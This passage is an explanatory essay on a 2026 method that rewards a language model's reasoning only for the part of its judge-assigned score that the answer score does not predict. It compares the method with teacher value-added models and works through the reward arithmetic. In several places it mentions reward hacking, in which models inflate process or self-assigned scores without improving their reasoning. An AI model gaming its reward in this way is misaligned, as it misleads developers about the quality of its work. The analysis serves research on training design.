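# Rewarding reasoning only for what the outcome score does not predict

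## The two scores, the prediction and the school precedent

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. A developer can train such a model by scoring the answer, the reasoning, or both, and making high-scoring text more likely. But good reasoning tends to come with good answers, so the reasoning score partly repeats the answer score. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding reasoning only by the amount its score exceeds what the answer's score predicts.

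American states have for decades applied a similar idea to education, judging some teachers and schools by how far their pupils' test results exceed a statistical prediction. Economists and statisticians have argued over whether the difference measures teaching. Much of that argument is about subtracting a prediction from a score, so some of it may apply to language models too.

### How sampled responses train a model

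A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The training program samples several responses to a prompt, scores each one, and adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. It then repeats this with new prompts and the updated model.

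A score of 0.7 means little by itself, because some prompts are easy and others hard. Shao, Wang and colleagues dealt with this in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) by comparing each response with the rest of the batch sampled for the same prompt. The resulting number is the group-relative advantage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning model, gives it as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

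where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of all $G$ responses (16 per question in that case). The mean covers the whole group, response $i$ included. Comparing response $i$ with the mean of the *other* responses would only multiply the numerator by $G/(G-1)$, the same constant for every response.

Suppose three responses to one prompt earn rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation about 0.22, which gives advantages of +1.39, −0.46 and −0.93. Training then raises the probability of the first response and lowers that of the other two. *COPO* (2025) also describes the rule as raising the probability of responses that score above the group average and lowering that of responses below it. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability.

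Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, they would have been exactly the same if the three rewards had been 0.63, 0.59 and 0.58. A spread of 0.05 can therefore change the model as much as a spread of 0.5. *Range-GRPO* (2026) builds on a variant that omits this division, so the narrower spread would produce advantages a tenth as large. If all the rewards are equal, both versions give advantages of zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes learning stalling this way when the sampled responses are too alike.

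Liu and colleagues sample eight responses per prompt and give every token in a response the same advantage, whether it belongs to the reasoning or to the answer. A bonus for good reasoning therefore also makes the answer in the same response more likely, even if that answer is bad.

### Scoring the answer and scoring the reasoning

An outcome reward is a score for the final answer alone. In mathematics and programming, a simple checker can compute it by comparing the answer with a key or running the code against tests. Requests for advice or an essay have no key, so developers commonly use a reward model, a language model that scores the quality of an answer and is usually trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

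A process reward is a score for the reasoning trace, the text the model writes before its final answer. It can grade each step or the trace as a whole. *DeepSeekMath* tried stepwise grading on mathematics. Each token received the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones, so a high reward for step three reinforced steps one to three but not step four. Open-ended prompts seldom allow this, because nobody can verify the individual steps of, for example, a piece of advice. Liu and colleagues instead use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's text, to grade the whole trace against a checklist specific to the prompt. They call this score the Thinking Checklist Reward.

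A second score is most attractive when outcome rewards nearly tie. If one response weighed the user's constraints and another ignored them but still reached an equally good answer, the outcome reward cannot separate them. But a process score also gives the model something new to exploit during training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, reports that outcome rewards can beat process rewards in reinforcement learning, and that process rewards are prone to severe reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Because of that danger, DeepSeek's researchers used neither learned outcome rewards nor learned process rewards when training on reasoning tasks.

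A developer who wants to use both scores has to combine them, and the obvious way is to add them. Before building the checklist reward, Liu and colleagues measured how much the two overlap. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score both the answers and the reasoning traces of Qwen3 models of several sizes, and found correlations between 0.459 and 0.503. Squaring these shows that a straight-line prediction from the outcome score accounts for 21 to 25 percent of the variance in the checklist scores. The remaining variance, roughly three quarters, presumably reflects both real differences in reasoning and noise in the judging. Because GPT-4o produced both scores, its biases may have raised the correlations.

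Adding the two scores counts what they share twice. Suppose the outcome score is $q + u$ and the process score is $q + v$, where $q$ is a quality the two share, $u$ is specific to the answer and $v$ is specific to the reasoning. Their sum is $2q + u + v$. If the scores contained only $q$, the doubling would do no harm, because the division by the standard deviation cancels any constant factor. When $u$ and $v$ are present, the doubling gives $q$ more weight relative to them, and much of the effect of a score that the developer added for the sake of $v$ is to repeat $q$. One can also argue for keeping the overlap, because if both scores are noisy measurements of $q$, their sum measures $q$ more accurately than either does alone.

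The proposal instead subtracts a baseline, which is a predicted or reference amount, from a score before giving any reward. The remainder is the surplus. Continuing the example, suppose the three responses have reasoning scores of 0.72, 0.70 and 0.32, and that in past experience a reasoning score is typically 0.8 times the outcome score.

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
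| Outcome reward | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Process reward | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Baseline (0.8 × outcome reward) | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Surplus | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Advantage, outcome reward alone | +1.39 | −0.46 | −0.93 |
| Advantage, outcome plus process reward | +1.20 | +0.05 | −1.25 |
| Advantage, outcome reward plus surplus | +0.93 | +0.46 | −1.39 |

The second response reasoned well but gave a mediocre answer. Training on the outcome reward alone discourages it. Adding the full reasoning score makes training roughly neutral towards it, and adding only the surplus makes training encourage it. The first response reasoned slightly better but gets no bonus, because its outcome score already predicted reasoning that good. The equal weights in this example exaggerate the effect, since Liu and colleagues multiply the surplus by only 0.05 before adding it.

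### Value-added models

A school's average test score depends heavily on which children attend it. A value-added model tries to correct for this by crediting a teacher or school with pupils' results beyond those predicted from earlier scores and background. In simplified form, the equation that Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015), in *Value-Added Modeling*, take as standard is

$$Y_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 X_{it} + \gamma_j + \varepsilon_{it}$$

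Here $Y_{it}$ is pupil $i$'s score this year and $Y_{i,t-1}$ is the same pupil's score last year. $X_{it}$ is background, such as poverty, language or the make-up of the class, $\gamma_j$ is the effect of teacher $j$, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is error. The coefficient on last year's score, $\beta_1$, is usually between 0.6 and 0.8. Some researchers estimate the coefficients and teacher effects together. Others first predict each pupil's score without reference to teachers, then average the residuals (actual score minus predicted score) over each teacher's pupils. This two-step method is more similar to the surplus.

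For example, a teacher might have three pupils of similar background, in a district where the best prediction of this year's score is 15 points plus 0.7 times last year's. The pupils scored 40, 50 and 70 last year, so the model predicts 43, 50 and 64. They score 47, 49 and 67. The residuals are +4, −1 and +3, and the teacher's value-added is their average, +2. The third pupil's score fell by three points but still counts in the teacher's favour, because pupils who score 70 one year typically drop six the next.

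States and districts attached serious consequences to such numbers. The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) lists pay, ranking, hiring, dismissal, tenure and school closings among the decisions they were used in. In Washington, DC, the IMPACT system based half of some teachers' ratings on value-added, and later 35 percent. According to Koedel and colleagues, the city immediately dismissed teachers rated ineffective, dismissed those rated minimally effective twice in a row, and paid bonuses to those rated highly effective.

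The policy spread quickly and then partly receded. The National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ), a group that favours rigorous evaluation, counted 15 states that linked test scores to teacher reviews in 2009. By 2015, 42 states and the District of Columbia required evaluations to consider student growth and achievement, according to Education Week's *Teaching Profession News in Brief* (2015). NCTQ's *State of the States 2022* (2022) counted 30 states using growth measures. Student growth is a wider category than value-added, and nearly half the states now rely mainly on growth percentiles, which rank a pupil's progress against that of pupils with similar earlier scores. *Student Growth Models* (Mills, 2025) found that every state still tracks growth in some form.

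Even if the scores were accurate, the consequences attached to them may not have improved teaching. The 2026 working paper *Why Does Education Policy so Frequently Disappoint?* reports that teacher evaluation raised achievement in Cincinnati, Dallas, Chicago and Washington, but did little or nothing in 44 state systems and in Houston. It attributes the disappointing results more to implementation than to design. The systems also differed in what they measured. According to Koedel and colleagues, Cincinnati's relied on peer evaluators who observed lessons, while Washington's combined value-added with observation and other measures. Their results are therefore only weak evidence about the effects of rewarding a residual.

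Critics of the numbers themselves have raised three objections that apply to any reward of this form. The first is sorting bias, which arises when principals or parents steer certain pupils to certain teachers for reasons the prediction misses, so that the teacher gets credit or blame for the pupils. The second is regression to the mean. An extreme noisy score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, so if a class was merely unlucky in last year's test, this year's teaching can look better than it was. The third is that people can manipulate the baseline, for instance by labelling more pupils as having special needs. They can also hold back in a good year to avoid raising the next year's target, which economists call the ratchet effect.

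### Where the two settings match and where they may part

The parts correspond fairly closely.

| In a school | In a training run |
|---|---|
| A pupil's score this year | The judge model's score for a reasoning trace |
| Last year's score and background | The outcome reward |
| The fitted prediction | The baseline |
| The teacher's average residual | The surplus |
| Pay, tenure or dismissal | A higher or lower probability for the response |

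In both settings, somebody fits a prediction to noisy scores and rewards the remainder, but nobody can directly observe the quality they want to reward. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021), a computing paper, gives teacher effectiveness as an example of such a quality, which a model must infer from test scores using assumptions that someone ought to state and test. The quality of a chain of reasoning must be inferred in much the same way. Subtracting a prediction can remove overlap, but it cannot make a poor proxy a good one, and whatever else the prediction misses stays in the remainder. The American Statistical Association names class size and private tutoring as factors that can be mistaken for the effect of teaching in this way. For a reasoning trace, the equivalent might be length, or a style that the judge model tends to score higher.

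One mismatch is the order of events. Students took last year's test before this year's teacher met them, so the teaching could not have affected it. But a language model writes its reasoning first, then bases its answer on that reasoning. If good reasoning improves the answer, it also raises the baseline subtracted from its own score, as happened to the first response in the example.

A teacher's rating also averages over more data than a surplus, which comes from one trace and one answer. The rating pools a whole class, often over several years, yet the American Statistical Association still found its standard errors large. Each training update averages over many responses, but that reduces only the errors that vary at random from one response to the next.

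Teachers can also learn the rule, anticipate next year's target and plan around it. The training loop in *DeepSeekMath* does not reward an individual response for its effect on later targets, because the program scores the response, updates the model and then samples new ones. A response that lowered later baselines by scoring badly would fall below its group's average, and training would make it rarer. This makes a deliberate ratchet less likely, at least in a model that does not reason about its own training. Simpler gaming is still possible, because training strengthens whatever scored well, planned or not. The second response in the example earned its bonus partly because its answer was mediocre. The same reasoning with an answer worth 0.9 would have earned nothing.

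## Building the reward, step by step

Liu and colleagues had to make a choice at each step of building the Thinking Checklist Reward, from writing the checklists to weighting the final sum. Other research groups have chosen differently.

### Writing a checklist for each prompt

The method starts with the BPO dataset, which pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. People supplied some of these preferences and GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, supplied others. Before training begins, Liu and colleagues give GPT-4o a prompt with both answers and instruct it to infer what the better answer addresses and the weaker one misses. These considerations become the standard for judging reasoning. GPT-4o writes each one as a short noun phrase about what to think about, not which steps to take. One item, apparently for a word puzzle, includes the note "focus on exact word constraints", followed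 by the required length and letters. Another concerns "timelines of adoption, obsolescence, and replacement".

The 13,827 training prompts have 70,482 checklist items in total, about five per prompt, and very few items repeat. All responses to a prompt are marked against the same checklist, which keeps their marks comparable. In a random sample of 5,000 items, the most common types were grounding the reasoning in the context of the question (18.5 percent), adapting it to the user (17.2 percent) and planning for completeness (15.9 percent). Only 7.3 percent were about checking evidence and facts. A high mark therefore depends more on attention to the user's question and needs than on factual accuracy.

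GPT-4o writes each checklist from two answers, without seeing any reasoning, and guesses what the writer of the better one would have considered. This probably makes the two scores overlap somewhat, because the checklist rewards the considerations that made an answer preferable. *RiT* (Tian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a closely related method, instead gives a language model examples of successful and failed reasoning traces. The model drafts criteria from these, then revises them to fill gaps and remove redundancy. Revision appears to matter, since a model trained with the revised criteria scored 89.2 on a long-form writing benchmark, against 86.4 with the first drafts.

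Fixed rules would take less compute than either kind of checklist. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) describes a reasoning score that gave 50 percent of its weight to exceeding 20 characters, 30 percent to words such as "therefore", and 20 percent to numbered lists. The score showed early promise in making outputs more readable, but it often led to reward hacking. Surface features like these earn marks less easily from a judge model with a checklist. But a trace may still gain marks by mentioning a consideration without working through it. One trace that Liu and colleagues present as an improvement includes the step "Ensure the answer is comprehensive and covers the most significant issues."

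### Marking the reasoning trace

The judge model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, marks the trace on each checklist item as very poor (2), poor (4), adequate (6), good (8) or excellent (10). To keep the marks stable, Liu and colleagues instruct it to be strict, identify flaws first, and explain each mark in a sentence or two. The prompt contains the trace and the checklist but not the user's question or the final answer, so a polished answer cannot directly raise the marks for the reasoning.

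Tian and colleagues use yes-or-no marks, which are simpler but coarser: with five items, they allow six possible averages, compared with 21 for five-level marks. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that changing the marking scale affects a judge model's reliability, and that more detailed instructions tend to make its marks more consistent across differently worded prompts. The choice of five levels therefore deserves its own test.

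The judge marks the whole checklist in one call. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 language models as graders of student essays and found that marks given in one call reflect an overall impression of the essay, known as a halo effect. Marking each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the effect in a test on the cheaper models, from a median correlation of 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgments as its main method for the same reason. In the checklist reward, a halo effect would make the five marks less informative than five independent ones. But Liu and colleagues sample 1,024 responses per batch, so marking each criterion separately would raise the number of calls from about 1,000 to more than 5,000.

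Letting the model in training mark its own reasoning would also save money. *Soft-SVeRL* tested self-marking with checklists and found that the model became too lenient and inflated its own rewards unless the researchers added a stabilising mechanism. Using a separate judge prevents the model from inflating its rewards in this way.

The program averages the marks and converts the average $\bar{s}$ into the process reward:

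$$r^{\text{chk}} = \left[\frac{\bar{s} - 6}{4}\right]_+$$

The subscript plus sign means that negative values become zero. An average mark of 6 gives a process reward of 0, a mark of 8 gives 0.5 and a mark of 10 gives 1.

Suppose a prompt has a four-item checklist and the model samples four responses. Response A receives marks of 10, 8, 8 and 6, which average 8 and give a process reward of 0.50. Response B receives 8, 8, 6 and 6, which average 7 and give 0.25. Response C receives four 8s, so its reward is also 0.50. Response D receives 6, 6, 6 and 4, which average 5.5 and would give −0.125, but the formula raises negative rewards to 0.

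Liu and colleagues say they use this conversion to reward reasoning that is better than adequate and to keep noisy low marks from dominating the reward. After the conversion, however, the program cannot distinguish an adequate trace from a terrible one. Mapping the full range from 2 to 10 onto 0 to 1 would preserve that difference.

The cut-off also makes the judge's severity important. If a judge marked every trace one point too low, comparing responses within a group would normally cancel the error. With the cut-off, the error would push some traces below 6, where their differences disappear. Sunkavalli found that judges with similar correlations to human scores differed in average severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, which is proportional to about 1.75 marks on the 2-to-10 scale, or almost a full level. Liu and colleagues had several judges score 500 responses and found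 the marks generally consistent, which supports the choice of judge but does not settle whether a 6 from this judge means adequate.

### Scoring the answer

A different model, an eight-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, scores the answer. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the series on 26 million pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model produces a single number, with no checklist or explanation. Liu and colleagues keep this score as the main training signal so that the new term supplements the usual objective.

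Checklists could score the answer too. *Check Your Work* (2026) does this with the criteria most relevant to each prompt and group of responses, and reports better results than with reward models that give one overall score. Tian and colleagues also use criteria for open-ended answers, but for questions with a known solution they check whether the answer is right. Using similar judges and criteria for the answer and the reasoning might make the two scores easier to compare, but the scores would also share more biases.

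The reward model's raw score $x$ has no natural upper or lower limit. The program moves any score below −25 up to −25 and any score above 70 down to 70, then rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1:

$$r^{\text{out}} = \frac{x + 25}{95}$$

In the example, suppose the answers in A and B each have a raw score of 51, and those in C and D each have 22.5. The outcome reward is then 0.8 for A and B, and 0.5 for C and D. The pairs of outcome and process rewards are A (0.8, 0.50), B (0.8, 0.25), C (0.5, 0.50) and D (0.5, 0).

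### How closely the scores move together

Liu and colleagues subtracted the overlap between the two scores before adding them, because the correlations ranged from 0.459 to 0.503. They also took these correlations as a sign that the checklist tracks something related to answer quality.

When they grouped responses by answer-score rank, reasoning scores still varied widely within each group, especially among the weaker answers. They want the surplus to capture this remaining variation.

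The overlap could be quite different in training, where Qwen3 scored the reasoning and the Skywork model scored the answer, instead of GPT-4o scoring both. GPT-4o tends to give related marks for supposedly separate qualities. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 of its judgments and found that correctness, completeness and style all loaded heavily on one factor (0.81, 0.84 and 0.81). That analysis concerned several marks for the same answer, whereas Liu and colleagues compared marks for an answer and for the reasoning before it. Still, two different scorers may share less of this kind of bias, which would leave less overlap to subtract.

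### Estimating the usual ratio

To predict the process reward from the outcome reward, the program keeps a running average, $\alpha$, of the ratio between them. After scoring response number $m$, it updates the average:

$$\alpha_m = 0.99\,\alpha_{m-1} + 0.01\,\min\left(\frac{r^{\text{chk}}}{r^{\text{out}} + 10^{-6}},\ 5\right)$$

The tiny number in the denominator prevents division by zero. The cap of 5 limits the effect of very bad answers. For example, a process reward of 0.5 with an outcome reward of 0.01 gives a ratio of about 50, which would raise $\alpha$ from 0.5 to almost 1 without the cap but raises it only to 0.545 with the cap.

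The ratios for A, B, C and D are 0.625, 0.3125, 1 and 0. They average 0.48, so 0.5 is a plausible value for $\alpha$, and the example keeps it fixed. In practice, each response changes $\alpha$ slightly before the program calculates that response's baseline.

Liu and colleagues use a running average because the relation between the scores can change during training. When they trained the model Qwen2.5-7B, $\alpha$ gradually fell. They attribute this to the outcome reward dominating the total, so that training improved answers faster than checklist scores. A ratio fixed at the start would have become too high. But with a decay of 0.99, a response loses half its influence on the average after 69 more responses, and one batch contains 1,024. The estimate therefore depends mostly on a small part of the current batch and can shift with the prompts in that part.

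Regression would be the more familiar tool. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) used it on a similar problem, including length as one of the predictors to adjust for the effect of a judge model's explanation length on its scores. For the checklist reward, a regression would estimate both an intercept and a slope, as the standard value-added equation does. A single ratio has no intercept, so it assumes that halving the outcome reward also halves the expected process reward. The two methods can still give similar predictions. For the four example responses, a least-squares line predicts process rewards of 0.375 for A and B and 0.25 for C and D, while the ratio predicts 0.40 and 0.25.

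The ratio depends on where the outcome scale begins. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that in reward models of this type only differences between scores have meaning, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. If the Skywork model gave every answer 15 points less, training on the outcome reward alone would proceed as before, provided no score hit the limits. But the outcome rewards would become 0.64 and 0.34, and A's baseline would be 1.9 times C's instead of 1.6 times. The limits of −25 and 70 therefore affect how strongly the subtraction favours weak answers.

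### Paying for the surplus

With $\alpha$ times the outcome reward as the baseline, the program keeps only the positive part of the surplus:

$$r^{\text{sur}} = \left[r^{\text{chk}} - \alpha\, r^{\text{out}}\right]_+$$

A response earns a bonus whenever its own ratio of process to outcome reward exceeds $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues discard negative values because they want the term to act only as an extra reward. In value-added models, by contrast, a pupil who falls short of the prediction lowers the teacher's rating. Keeping negative values here would penalise B by 0.15 and D by 0.25 before weighting.

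The last component is a format reward, which is 1 if the response places its reasoning and answer inside the required markers and 0 otherwise. The program needs these markers to separate the two texts. The total reward is

$$r = 0.9\,r^{\text{out}} + 0.1\,r^{\text{fmt}} + 0.05\,r^{\text{sur}}$$

and the program limits it to between 0 and 1. An answer with the maximum outcome reward and correct format already earns 1, so it cannot gain anything from a surplus. Strictly, Liu and colleagues reserve the name Thinking Checklist Reward for the final term, 0.05 times the positive part of the surplus.

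| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Process reward | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Baseline (0.5 × outcome reward) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Surplus | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Positive part | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Bonus (0.05 × positive part) | 0.0050 | 0.0000 | 0.0125 | 0.0000 |
| Total reward, with correct format | 0.8250 | 0.8200 | 0.5625 | 0.5500 |

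A and C reasoned equally well, but C's bonus is two and a half times as large because its answer is worse. A's total reward is still much higher. The group-relative advantages are +1.02 for A, +0.98 for B, −0.95 for C and −1.05 for D. Without the bonus they would be +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D, so the bonus changes little in this group.

When the answer scores tie, the same bonus can determine the advantages by itself. If C and D were the only two responses, their rewards would differ by 0.0125, but dividing by the standard deviation would turn this into advantages of +1 and −1. Even with a weight of only 0.05, C's bonus adds as much to the reward as 1.3 points of raw answer score. Taken at face value, a lead of 1.3 points means people would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 79 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues chose their settings from default recipes and common practice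 and used them for all five models they trained, without tuning them for each one.

Other methods combine the scores without subtracting anything. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained a small model on mathematics with fixed mixtures, giving the process reward a weight of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 and the outcome reward the rest. Fixed mixtures are easy to understand and need no running estimate, but they don't remove any of the overlap between the two rewards.

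*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) argues that adding the reasoning and answer scores treats good reasoning and good answers as separate goals and does not specifically reward achieving both in one response. Its method, for locating objects in images, multiplies the two scores instead. Multiplying the example scores gives 0.40 for A and 0.25 for C, so the same reasoning is worth more when it comes with a better answer. Under the surplus, it is worth less.

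Tian and colleagues take a weighted average of the two scores, then set the reward to the lower of that average and the answer's score. With equal weights, reasoning scored 0.9 and an answer scored 0.5 would average 0.7, but the reward would be 0.5. The reasoning score can therefore lower the reward below the answer's score but never raise it above. In their experiments on long-form writing, this rule gave steadier improvements than the weighted average alone.

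## Does subtraction remove the overlap?

Liu and colleagues subtract the baseline to avoid double-counting what the outcome and process rewards share. But the total reward still includes the outcome reward, with a weight of 0.9. For any response that earns a bonus, subtracting a multiple of the outcome reward is therefore the same as slightly reducing that weight.

### The same two scores with different weights

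Let $o$ be the outcome reward and $c$ the process reward. The format reward can be left out, because it is the same for every correctly formatted response. When $c$ is greater than $\alpha o$, the surplus is positive and the total is

$$0.9\,o + 0.05\,(c - \alpha o) = (0.9 - 0.05\alpha)\,o + 0.05\,c$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the two scores, and group-relative advantages depend only on the ratio of the process weight to the outcome weight. If the program simply added the process reward, the ratio would be 0.05/0.9, or 0.0556. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, it is 0.05/0.875, or 0.0571, about 3 percent higher. The cap on individual ratios prevents $\alpha$ from exceeding 5, and even at 5 the ratio is 0.05/0.65, about 38 percent higher than with simple addition.

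So when every response in a group has a positive surplus and $\alpha$ is 0.5, subtracting the baseline makes the process reward count for slightly more. A developer could get the same advantages without a baseline by adding the whole process reward with a weight of 0.0514 instead of 0.05.

Subtraction does not reduce the double counting either. Suppose again that $o = q + u$ and $c = q + v$, where $q$ is the quality the two scores share. Simple addition gives $0.95q + 0.9u + 0.05v$. Subtraction with $\alpha$ at 0.5 gives $0.925q + 0.875u + 0.05v$. The weight of $q$ relative to $u$ rises slightly, from 1.056 to 1.057. Subtracting a multiple of the outcome reward removes equal amounts of $q$ and $u$, so it cannot remove only the shared part.

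If the surplus is zero or negative, the response earns $0.9\,o$ and no bonus. One formula covers both cases:

$$r = \max\{\,0.9\,o,\;\; (0.9 - 0.05\alpha)\,o + 0.05\,c\,\}$$

### When the surplus is uncorrelated with the outcome

A more modest aim would be to make the bonus itself unrelated to the outcome reward, whatever happens to the total. Before the program replaces negative values with zero, the covariance between the surplus and the outcome reward is

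$$\text{Cov}(c - \alpha o,\; o) = \text{Cov}(c, o) - \alpha\,\text{Var}(o) = (\beta - \alpha)\,\text{Var}(o)$$

where $\beta = \text{Cov}(c,o)/\text{Var}(o)$ is the slope of the least-squares line that predicts the process reward from the outcome reward. As long as the outcome rewards vary at all, this covariance is zero only if $\alpha$ equals $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is smaller than the slope, some of the overlap stays in the surplus. If $\alpha$ is larger, the surplus tends to fall as answers improve.

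The program averages the ratio $c/o$ instead of estimating this slope. If the process reward is typically $a + \beta o$, the ratio is then $\beta + a/o$, and its average is $\beta$ plus $a$ times the average of $1/o$. This average equals the slope only when $a$ is zero, meaning that the line passes through the origin.

Two invented cases show how much the result of subtraction can differ from the correct residual. In both, the outcome reward predicts the process reward perfectly, so the correct residual is zero for every response.

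| | Weak answer | Middling answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| **Case 1: slope 0.25, average ratio 0.79** | | | |
| Process reward | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Surplus | 0.083 | −0.025 | −0.133 |
| **Case 2: slope 1.00, average ratio 0.46** | | | |
| Process reward | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Surplus | −0.083 | 0.025 | 0.133 |

In Case 1 the program subtracts too much, and only the weak answer earns a bonus. In Case 2 it subtracts too little, leaving 54 percent of the original covariance, and the strong answer earns the largest bonus.

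Real training could resemble either case. Merely adequate reasoning gets a process reward of zero, so if weak answers usually follow weak reasoning, the data would look more like Case 2. But the average ratio, unlike the slope, also depends on where the outcome scale starts, so the ratio and the slope would match only by coincidence.

Liu and colleagues found that the surplus stayed above zero on average while training Qwen2.5-7B. They take this as evidence that the outcome reward does not fully account for the checklist signal. However, the surplus is a positive part, so it cannot be negative, and its average is above zero whenever even one response earns a bonus. It averages 0.028 in Case 1 and 0.053 in Case 2, even though the process reward adds no information in either. The correlation between the surplus and the outcome reward would be more informative.

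That correlation is best measured among responses to the same prompt, because those are the responses training compares. Across prompts, the two scores may rise together just because some prompts are easier. A single $\alpha$ for all prompts can at best match a typical slope.

Even with the right slope, taking the positive part of the residual (setting negative values to zero) can bring back a correlation with the outcome, because reasoning scores vary more among weak answers, as Liu and colleagues found. For a normally distributed residual with a mean of zero, the positive part averages about 0.4 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 0.30 for weak answers and 0.15 for strong ones, their positive parts would average 0.12 and 0.06, so weak answers would earn twice the bonus on average even though the residual itself was uncorrelated with the outcome.

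### When the answers tie

A process reward is most useful when the outcome rewards tie, but this is also where the subtraction does least. If every answer in a group has the same outcome reward, $\alpha o$ is a constant, and subtracting it changes nothing because the advantage formula already subtracts the group's mean. The baseline then only sets the cut-off below which a trace earns no bonus.

Suppose four answers all have an outcome reward of 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the cut-off is 0.40.

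| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Positive part of surplus | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Advantage, whole process reward added | +0.97 | +0.65 | 0.00 | −1.62 |
| Advantage, surplus with negatives kept | +0.97 | +0.65 | 0.00 | −1.62 |
| Advantage, positive part only | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

Taking the positive part makes training treat the third trace as if it were as bad as the fourth. The cut-off erases more differences in reasoning when the tied answers are better. If the answers had tied at 0.2, the cut-off would have been 0.10 and the advantages would have been the same as with simple addition. If they had tied at 0.8 with $\alpha$ at 0.7, no trace would have reached the cut-off of 0.56, and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

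When all the answers in a group get the same score, dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of a bonus's size. If only one of eight responses has a positive surplus, its advantage is +2.65 and the others' are −0.38, whether the surplus is 0.2 or 0.002. On a five-item checklist, marking one item "good" instead of "adequate" changes the total reward by at most 0.005, but in a tied group this can determine which response training reinforces.

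*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a general version of this problem. When a program divides by the standard deviation, the minimum noise in its updates is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so a prompt with a tenth of the reward variance has ten times the minimum noise.

Some training programs filter out groups in which all rewards are equal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this filter as a main difference between DAPO, the training method that Liu and colleagues adapted, and the earlier GRPO. Liu and colleagues switched the filter off. With it on, a single tiny surplus would be enough to keep a group, because it would make the group's rewards unequal.

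The running average also has a side effect when responses tie exactly. Because $\alpha$ changes with every response, responses in one group have slightly different baselines, and their advantages depend on the order in which they are scored. Suppose all eight have an outcome reward of 0.8 and a process reward of 0.5, and $\alpha$ starts at 0.5. Each response raises $\alpha$ a little, which makes the next surplus about 0.001 smaller. The rewards differ by only about 0.00005 from one response to the next, but the advantages run from +1.54 for the first response scored to −1.51 for the last.

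This should be rare with a reward model, whose scores seldom tie exactly. It would be common with a checker that marks answers right or wrong. Holding $\alpha$ fixed while scoring each batch would prevent it.

### The work of the positive part

If the program kept negative surpluses, the reweighting identity would hold for every response, and the method would be simple addition with slightly different weights. So at ordinary values of $\alpha$, any substantial difference from simple addition must come from taking the positive part.

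Because of the positive part, better reasoning adds nothing to the total until the process reward exceeds the baseline. Beyond that point, each additional 0.1 of process reward adds 0.005.

The gate makes little difference when answers differ clearly in quality. For the earlier responses A to D, the surplus gives advantages of +1.02, +0.98, −0.95 and −1.05, while adding the whole process reward with the same weight would have given +1.04, +0.95, −0.91 and −1.09. The gate matters mainly in groups where the outcome rewards are nearly equal, as in the tied example. An experiment that compares the surplus with simple addition therefore mostly tests the gate, and provides little evidence about whether removing overlap is useful.

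### Methods that adjust for correlation directly

Several 2026 methods measure the correlations between rewards and use them to adjust the training signal. Most of these methods were designed for more than two rewards, and most leave the balance between the rewards unchanged when there are only two.

**Regression residuals.** Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, subtract what a regression predicts, which is what the average ratio only approximates. They start with scores for several aspects of an answer, such as factual reliability and communication style, and add a general preference score from the same series of reward models that Liu and colleagues used. To avoid rewarding the same aspects twice, they keep only the part of the preference score that the other scores do not predict. For two normalised rewards $A_1$ and $A_2$ with correlation $\rho$, the residual is

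$$\frac{A_2 - \rho A_1}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}$$

This is uncorrelated with $A_1$ by construction, provided that the estimate of $\rho$ is accurate. Negative values stay in.

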